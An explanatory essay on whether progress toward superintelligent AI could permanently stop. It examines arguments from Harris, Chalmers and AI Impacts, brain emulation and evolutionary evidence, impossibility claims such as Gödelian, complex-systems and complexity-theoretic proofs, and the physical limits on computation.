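# Could progress toward superintelligent AI stop, and what would have to be true for it never to arrive?

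## The argument and what its words mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans, and large groups of human experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A nearer milestone is human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, which would be about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, note in *From AGI to ASI* that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach AGI in the next decade.

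Most discussion of superintelligence is about when it might arrive and how dangerous it would be, rather than whether it will arrive at all. A common view is that it almost certainly will, because only a permanent halt to progress could prevent it. Part of the reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design even better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument assumes that the first such machine already exists, so it takes further premises to show that someone will build it.

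### Harris's three premises

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris supplied them in a 2016 TED talk. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris told the audience that anyone who doubts superintelligence must find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence comes down to physical systems processing information.
2. People will go on making their intelligent machines better.
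3. Human beings are not at the summit of intelligence, and probably not even close to it.

Harris supports the premise about physical systems with the example of the brain, which is made of atoms and thinks flexibly across many subjects. He argues that people will keep improving AI if they can, because they want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer and to understand economies and the climate, and intelligence helps with all of these. To support the premise that humans are not near the peak of intelligence, he asks the audience to picture a line with a chicken at one end, then ordinary people, then the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people on record. He thinks it would be odd if the line ended just past von Neumann.

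Harris's argument doesn't depend on how fast progress is. "Any progress is enough to get us into the end zone," he says, and neither exponential growth nor Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power on chips) has to continue. He pictures superintelligence as a fixed level that machines keep moving towards, so he calls it a non sequitur to answer that it is 50 or 100 years away. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the explosion would come by 2021. Those missed dates don't count against Harris's argument, because he names no year, but this also means that no amount of waiting could show his prediction to be wrong.

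Some present-day denials miss the argument for this reason. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to create such machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key innovations still lie ahead. The need for more innovations affects when the machines could arrive, but not Harris's premises. The doubt about whether they are possible does bear on those premises, but not knowing a method is weak evidence that none exists, and equally weak evidence that people will find one.

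However, the claim that any progress is enough has a gap. A machine that closed half the remaining distance to the mark every year would improve forever and never reach it. Harris also needs the gains to add up to the full distance, and he does not list this among his assumptions.

Harris allows one exception in the talk, a catastrophe that stops computer hardware and software from getting better. He suggests a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. He says the event would have to block improvement permanently, "generation after generation", and would be close to the worst thing in human history. He had made the same exception a year earlier in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris, 2015), where he wrote that we will keep producing better computers unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way.

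This exception is too narrow. Harris says that we will improve our technology "if we are at all able to", but several things could make us unable to. Research methods could reach a ceiling, chips or electricity could run short, or discoveries could get harder more quickly than researchers get better at making them. Civilisation would survive any of these. It would also survive a lasting ban on the research, which Harris passes over with the remark that there is "no brake to pull".

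### Two more careful versions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already set the argument out in stricter form. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument climbs from one to the next:

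- There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.
- So there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

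For the step to human level, Chalmers argues that people could in principle copy the workings of a brain, or produce intelligence deliberately, since evolution produced it without design. The step beyond human level rests on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because people who have one that reaches human level can refine it and run it for longer. For the last step, Chalmers adapts Good's reasoning and requires every generation of machines to be more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed amount. This closes the gap in Harris's version, because fixed gains add up. The argument then depends on a question of fact, whether cleverer designers really would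 keep producing proportionately cleverer machines. Chalmers regards the assumption that they would as the most crucial in the whole argument.

A "defeater" is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters, and motivational ones, where people or machines do not want to continue or actively prevent others from continuing. He does not define the term as whatever would prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If people lack the capacity, a premise of the argument is false, and the lack does not count as a defeater. Chalmers admits that resource shortages could be classified either way.

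Because of that clause, all of Chalmers's premises could be true and superintelligence could still never arrive, for example if governments banned the research and never lifted the ban. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, although he doubts that active prevention would succeed indefinitely. His claim is therefore conditional, and anyone who wants to say that superintelligence *will* come has to argue separately that no defeater will last.

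Chalmers also assumes less than Harris at the start. Some critics held that intelligence is more than information processing. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument doesn't depend on equating the two, and that its steps still follow if a critic replaces "intelligence" with "understanding". He also measures intelligence only by what a system does, which sets aside the question of whether a machine would be conscious.

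A third version comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives a ten-step argument in two halves, first that superhuman AI is very likely feasible, and second that people will very likely create it if it is. The first half distinguishes what is physically possible from what anyone could bring about on purpose. For example, the exact movement of the water at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes is physically possible, since it has just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. AI Impacts judges that intelligence is not like this. That seems reasonable, because any system with the right abilities would count, so nobody has to recreate one particular brain down to the last molecule.

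The second half is about incentives. Superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, and its makers could probably keep a large part of that value. But legal or social consequences might cancel the incentive, and AI Impacts calls this step "relatively uncertain". Harris's version of this step is that people will keep going because intelligence is valuable.

### Where the bar stands

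The three versions predict slightly different things. AI Impacts counts a set of systems as superhuman if together they match humans at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. That standard is far easier to meet than Chalmers's, which uses a comparison with a mouse. Whether "never" is plausible depends partly on which standard one uses.

Genewein and colleagues offer more practical definitions. Human-level AI performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already outperform people at many things, so the first human-level system will also be superhuman in a number of respects. Superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The comparison is with groups rather than one person because a superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

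Exceptional performance in a few fields does not meet this definition. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Either would be a notable achievement for a team of experts, but the definition requires performance at that level in nearly every field.

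Comparing AI with humans is awkward because humans get better tools. A mathematician can do more with a computer than without one, and more still with an AI system. If the humans in the comparison may always use the latest technology, they may use the AI system too, and the system working alone can never beat humans who have its help. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. "Superintelligence will never arrive" would then be true by definition, whatever machines could do.

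Genewein and colleagues therefore fix the human baseline. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. The experts have computers and libraries but no modern AI, and ten years would not be enough for them to build a superintelligence first. A superintelligence must reliably outperform such groups, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Chalmers likewise fixes the baseline at current human standards, so that people with computer implants in their brains cannot raise it.

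The team considered one other definition, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. They set it aside, partly because it could be much harder to meet, as people may still contribute something useful long after machines have far surpassed them.

The definitions also differ on whether speed counts as intelligence. Harris imagines a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence. Such a machine might well pass the 2010 test, which is based on results, on problems that require only thinking. It would have less of an advantage where the work has to wait for experiments.

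### Slow progress, a stall and a permanent stop

Progress could slow, stall or stop permanently, and these futures could look alike for a decade. If progress slows, abilities still rise, but at a lower rate. If it stalls, abilities improve little or not at all for years or decades, after which progress may resume. Unless gains shrink towards a limit, "never" requires a permanent stop.

History has examples of the milder cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, drew up four scenarios for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) gives a historical precedent for each of the first three. The precedent for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The precedent for slower progress is the discovery of antibiotics, which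 flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as researchers used up what existing methods could easily find. The precedent for continued progress is Moore's law, which held for five decades.

Aircraft speed has now been on a plateau for some sixty years for practical reasons. Physics permits faster flight, and supersonic airliners have carried passengers. Nobody can tell from the plateau alone whether it will last. The same would hold for AI. A permanent stop looks like a temporary stall while it is happening, so evidence that superintelligence will never arrive has to be evidence about the cause of the stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a sharp drop in investment and diminishing returns from larger training runs among the possible causes of a stall. Investors can come back. Diminishing returns might be harder to reverse, but a new method could get around them.

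If progress stalled for a thousand years because people failed to find the right ideas, Chalmers's prediction of superintelligence within centuries would be false, but Harris's could still be true.

### How developers make and run current models

Whether people can keep improving their machines depends on how they make them. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculating units. Adjustable numbers called weights set the strengths of the connections between the units. During pre-training, developers have the network predict missing or upcoming pieces of an enormous quantity of text and other data, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen.

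Post-training then prepares the model for use. Developers train it on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check that the answer is correct. Running the finished model is called inference. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and letting them reason for longer often improves their answers. Developers also add software that lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and they call the combined system an agent.

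Progress draws on data, better methods and compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Methods have higher algorithmic efficiency when they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so twice the compute with methods three times as efficient is a sixfold increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs, but that gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use. A limit on one of these sources of progress would not necessarily limit the others.

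### Ways the conclusion could fail

Harris's three premises, together with the unstated one that gains add up, leave four places where the argument could break:

- *Intelligence is something physical systems do, so machines can have it.* This fails if human thought depends on something that no artificial system can reproduce, or that people could never manage to build even though physics allows it.
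- *Humans are nowhere near the peak.* This fails if the highest possible intelligence lies only a little above ours, or if intelligence beyond the human level brings too little extra ability to clear the bar.
- *Gains add up.* This fails if each advance is so much smaller than the one before that the total never reaches superintelligence, however long the work goes on.
- *People will keep improving their machines.* This fails if training methods reach a ceiling and nobody finds better ones, if compute, energy or money runs out, if research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up, if governments ban the work, or if a catastrophe ends it. In every one of these cases the obstacle would have to last for ever.

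## Whether a machine can do what a human brain does

Harris's first premise is that intelligence comes down to physical systems processing information. This premise has to support both the claim that an artificial system could in principle do what a human brain does and the claim that people could build such a system with the time and resources they will ever have. If the second claim were false for every route to human-level AI, superintelligence would never arrive.

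Most support for the premise comes from Chalmers's two arguments for the step to human-level AI, one about simulating a brain and one about evolution.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers sets out the simulation argument in three steps. First, the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ appear to. Second, people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Third, if they do, they will have created human-level AI.

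In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what emulating a human brain would require, drawing on an Oxford workshop with neuroscientists and computing experts. In the approach they focus on, technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain, software would trace its neurons and connections from the images, and a computer would run the resulting model. This would require a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but not an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence.

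The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which the fine structure stops mattering. Computers have such a level, because anyone who knows the bits and the logic can work out what a program will do without tracking the electric currents. Turbulent fluids don't, and predicting their large movements means simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain turned out to be like a turbulent fluid. Where the level lies also determines how much computing power an emulation needs:

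| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Arithmetic operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

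Most of the workshop's participants expected one of the first three levels to be enough. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and supercomputers have since passed the first figure in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if electrophysiology is enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg later found a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. These forecasts are old, but the case against "never" doesn't depend on when emulation arrives. The forecasts also depend on scanning as well as on computers, and in 2008 it was unclear how much a scan of a synapse's shape could reveal about its strength.

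One objection to brain emulation is that brains are chaotic. Tiny disturbances can grow into different decisions, so an emulation would soon drift away from the person it copied. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that the original brain is noisy too, and would have behaved differently if the noise had been slightly different. The emulation only has to behave in a way the original might have.

### What evolution shows

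The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this could mean either that engineers could rerun evolution inside a computer, or simply that the problem is not extremely hard, since a blind process solved it.

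Rerunning evolution on a computer looks infeasible without shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom start with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects in the world, give each as many neurons as a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of them in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the detail of the model. The most powerful supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶, and another century of Moore's law would not have closed the gap. Engineers could avoid much of the waste in evolution, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

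The remaining claim, that the problem can't be extremely hard, faces an objection. Suppose intelligence is so difficult to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded, as we do. Any observer who evolved would find this, however unlikely it was, so we seem unable to learn anything about the difficulty from our own existence.

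How much this objection weakens the argument depends on how to reason from the fact that one exists, which is unsettled. The self-indication assumption holds that your existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. Under this assumption, someone who starts out undecided between easy and extremely hard evolution should consider the easy version about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one. That removes the objection, but many people find the principle too strong, because anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it.

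The rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, tells people to reason as if they were a random pick from all observers. On this view, human evolution is uninformative by itself, but other parts of the fossil and animal record still count as evidence, because we would be here to study them whether or not other animals had become intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently of us. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also evolved impressive intelligence on their own. A crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Getting from a worm to a crow therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

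In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that this evidence doesn't rule out. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The step from crows or chimpanzees to humans may instead be very hard. Or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, in which case the luck came earlier in evolution.

The timing of evolution also gives some evidence about how many improbable steps intelligence needed. The Earth has supported life for about four billion years and will probably remain habitable for about another billion. Suppose that intelligence needed several steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the whole life of the planet. On the rare planets where all the steps happened in time, they would be spread fairly evenly, and the time left at the end would be about as long as the typical gap between them. A billion years left over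 therefore suggests that there were few steps. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the timing is only weak evidence of how improbable each step was, and a single step could have needed enormous luck.

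Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible, although under the self-sampling assumption the evidence remains compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. The simulation argument is stronger on this point because billions of brains now exist, however unlikely they were to evolve, and engineers can take one apart and study it.

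### Gödel's theorem and the physics of the brain

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match the human mind. He relied on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The same limit applies to a computer that follows fixed rules. Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can see that the unprovable statement is true and therefore can't be such a machine.

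But the mathematician can see only that the statement is true *if the rules are consistent*, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could expect to check this by looking at rules complicated enough to describe a human brain. Lucas would have to establish that human reasoning is consistent, and that a human can recognise the consistency of any machine proposed as an equal. This is hard to believe, because mathematicians make mistakes and contradict themselves.

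Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved a related limit on AI systems that are both accurate and trusted. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Such a system can't match humans on every problem, because humans can easily and provably solve some problems that it can't. This limit doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a system that errs occasionally, or fails on a few specially built puzzles, could still far exceed people at virtually all tasks.

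The physicist Roger Penrose also held that no computer could reproduce human thought, and proposed that thought depends on quantum processes in the brain that follow no algorithm. His proposal requires physics beyond current quantum theory, because a conventional computer with enough time and memory can calculate anything an ordinary quantum computer can. Sandberg and Bostrom report that there is no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry. Estimates suggest that delicate quantum states in neurons would last less than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short to affect nerve signals, although defenders of the idea have suggested ways the brain might protect them.

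Even if Penrose were right, Chalmers points out, the brain would still be a physical mechanism, and engineers might build an artificial one that used the same process. Penrose's view would rule out superintelligent AI forever only if people could never exploit this physics outside a living brain. Otherwise, it would mean that today's chips are the wrong hardware. Even that looks doubtful for mathematics, the field Lucas and Penrose relied on, now that AI systems on ordinary chips construct research-level proofs.

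Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher whom Chalmers discusses, argued in 1972 that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols, which is how many AI programs of the time worked. His argument did not rule out machines made of simple connected units that work below the level of symbols, and today's neural networks are roughly that kind of machine.

### Ability and consciousness

In well-known objections to machine minds from the early 1980s, John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave just like a person and still understand nothing, or have no mind at all. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks a copy of the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important features of its mind. But his case for superintelligence doesn't depend on who is right, because he measures intelligence only by what a system does.

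Consciousness would affect what a machine can do only if it were non-physical and also influenced the brain's behavior. A simulation of the brain's physical parts might then behave differently from the original. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it influences the brain. He thinks people might be able to reproduce its effects even if it did, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

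### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from mathematics in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their case, it runs as follows:

1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
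4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as, among other things, one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and which a modeller cannot average over time and space without losing information. They conclude that no statistical model can fit the data such systems produce.

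The argument holds only if mathematics can never do this. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, replies that the book shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with current techniques. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To show that no model will ever work, they would have to prove that no other type could exist, and they don't. Rapaport also notes that a complex-systems textbook they cite describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that these systems are beyond understanding.

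The third step is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a process, which means reproducing how it works inside, from producing the same results by another method. Most AI researchers want the results. They also don't need perfection, because people aren't perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have never met that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

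A copy of a brain also wouldn't have to predict exactly what the original would do. Weather models can produce realistic weather for a day three months ahead, even though they can't forecast the exact weather on that day. An emulated engineer could likewise make different decisions from the original, as long as the designs were as good.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and that no suitable data exists for training a machine to master it. Developers have since used ordinary text to train models that converse fluently on almost any subject. Critics can dispute whether this fluency is mastery, but developers achieved it without a mathematical model of conversation.

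### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But they claim that nobody can find the right program by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time. If this held for every route to human-level AI, superintelligent AI would never arrive.

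They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the ways humans behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program that behaves in a roughly human way and fits in her computer's memory.

"Roughly" is a very low bar here. Write *B* for the set of all possible behaviours and *B(s)* for those that a human might show in situation *s*. A program *A* passes if

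Pr[*A(s)* is in *B(s)*] ≥ |*B(s)*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The last term is a small margin above chance. It may shrink as *n*, the length of the description of a situation, increases, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success stays within the same kind of limit on how fast it can shrink.

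The proof links this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies examples of strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs would grow faster than every fixed power of the length of the strings. (As usual in this field, the result rests on the widely held belief that a large family of hard problems has no fast general solution.)

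Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to the method.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the labels must be predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly aren't.
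5. The method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no method can do that, the fast learning method does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because quickly learning the parts and putting them together would be a fast way to learn the whole, which they argue is impossible.

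Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. The method in step 1 learns from human behaviour, but step 2 gives it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate quickly. A method might work very well on the first kind of data and fail on the second. The same letter, *D*, stands for both, so the change is easy to miss.

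Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid the problem by requiring the method to learn from any data at all. The proof would then hold, but it would show only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It would not show that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable patterns.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in the ImageNet collection. Nothing in the mathematics changes, so the proof would make that task intractable too, yet neural networks learned it more than a decade ago. The proof would also make it intractable to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. These tasks are learnable because the data have structure and some learning methods start with assumptions that suit it. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet were of a type well suited to natural images. Human behaviour also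 has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar.

Current language models also fit badly with the proof's conclusion. They do far better than chance at predicting how a long passage of human writing continues, and Dr. Ingenia only has to beat chance by a small margin. No single success can refute the theorem, because it concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex. But van Rooij and colleagues say the difficulty should already be overwhelming at the complexity of real life.

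A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers basing such a proof on people's ability to carry out algorithms, since some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce results that no learner could predict from examples. However, people usually work through long algorithms on paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps might have a much easier task. Often the code is also available, and a learner could use it.

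Guerzhoy doesn't prove that human-like behaviour is learnable, and he allows that people may never find a learning method with the right starting assumptions. Even if the proof were repaired, it would cover only learning from records of what people do. The theorem would not rule out emulating a brain, because Dr. Ingenia never gets to look inside one. It also would not rule out a system that is better than people at everything but solves problems in an unhuman way, because such a system would fail her test.

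## How much room there is above human intelligence

A machine that matched the brain would not yet be a superintelligence. There also has to be plenty of room above the human level. The limits under which the brain evolved are firmer evidence of that room than Harris's line from a chicken to von Neumann, which is only an appeal to intuition.

### What held the brain back

Evolution worked under restrictions that engineers mostly avoid. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists several, including limits on the brain's volume and energy supply, limits on the size of the genome, slow and unreliable components, and the inability to start again with a new design. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

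| Constraint | In the brain | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | As much as the owner can buy and cool |
| Size | Small enough for a baby's head to pass through the birth canal | A building or several |
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | At most about 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light |
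| Inherited information | A genome of about 1 gigabyte | Whatever fits in storage |
| Redesign | Gradual changes to existing parts | Engineers can start again |

Slow signals also limit how large a brain can usefully be. A signal travelling at 120 metres a second takes more than a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of tissue. Light travels over 300 kilometres in that time, so parts of a machine could be in different cities and still exchange signals about as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

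The genome is far too small to specify the brain's 10¹⁴ or more connections one by one, so each person has to learn nearly everything from scratch, and loses it at death. Developers can save the weights of a trained network and load them into another computer.

Human intelligence is also recent. On an evolutionary timescale, people began to farm, write and build machines almost as soon as they were able to. This suggests that we have roughly the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilisation, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the maximum possible. Even human biology probably allows for more intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that, if scientists understood the genetics of intelligence, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos could add up to 24 IQ points.

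However, removing a constraint does not automatically produce more intelligence. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people do. Fast processors sit idle if data reaches them late, and Carlsmith notes that memory and communication are often the bottleneck. One of the brain's limits may even have helped it. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might not develop such models because it might never need them. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

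### How far the brain is from the limits of physics

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) releases at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 of energy into the surroundings. Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Carlsmith applies this to the brain:

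1. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvins, so each erasure costs at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. A power of 20 watts supplies 20 joules every second.
3. Dividing 20 by 3 × 10⁻²¹ gives a maximum of roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to match the brain is much lower, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. He reaches it mainly by counting the signals that cross the brain's synapses and allowing between 1 and 100 operations for each. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Most of Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for brain emulation are higher because emulation means reproducing the brain's inner workings, while Carlsmith's estimate is only for matching its performance.

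The physical limit is measured in bit erasures and the estimate for the brain in operations, and the number of bits erased per operation varies. Their ratio, at least 70,000, therefore doesn't show how far below the limit the brain operates. An ordinary operation turns two numbers into one, so it discards information. With 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits, which would lower the maximum to about 9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Carlsmith cites an estimate that today's most efficient digital circuits erase 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower it to about 10¹⁹.

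The error can also go the other way. A computer that always kept enough information to reconstruct its inputs would not have to erase anything, so Landauer's principle would not limit its operations. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes this approach, called reversible computing, as the only way around the limit. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating the bricks needed for a new bridge from the mortar in an old one, which works well if the old bridge is brick but poorly if it is steel. Nobody knows whether the brain's operations resemble a computer's closely enough for the conversion to work.

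There is more direct evidence that the brain is far from the limit. When a neuron in the cortex fires, it releases over ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (Landauer's minimum), and the signal it sends may carry only about one bit. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) also puts the brain's energy use far above this minimum, but argues that energy still severely restricts what the brain can compute. Both can be true because neurons use a lot of energy and the body can supply only a limited amount.

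Today's chips are far from the limit too. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware. Carlsmith's figures suggest that digital computers use 100,000 to a million times the minimum energy for each bit they erase, and that progress may level off at 1,000 to 100,000 times that minimum. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) concludes that conventional digital computers would need a lot of energy to go far beyond human performance.

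That is probably right, but machines can use a lot of energy. The V100, a processor on sale when Carlsmith wrote, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 300 watts. Ten of them reach his central figure of 10¹⁵ and use 3 kilowatts, or 150 times the power of a brain. A gigawatt would run more than 300,000 of these sets of ten, not counting the power needed for cooling or extra memory. If matching a brain actually took 10²¹ operations a second, the processors for one brain would need 3 gigawatts. On Carlsmith's central estimate, machines can exceed the brain's computation by using more power, even though they are much less efficient.

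The physical limits on computation are so high that they hardly matter. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though at that limit its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

### The best possible agent

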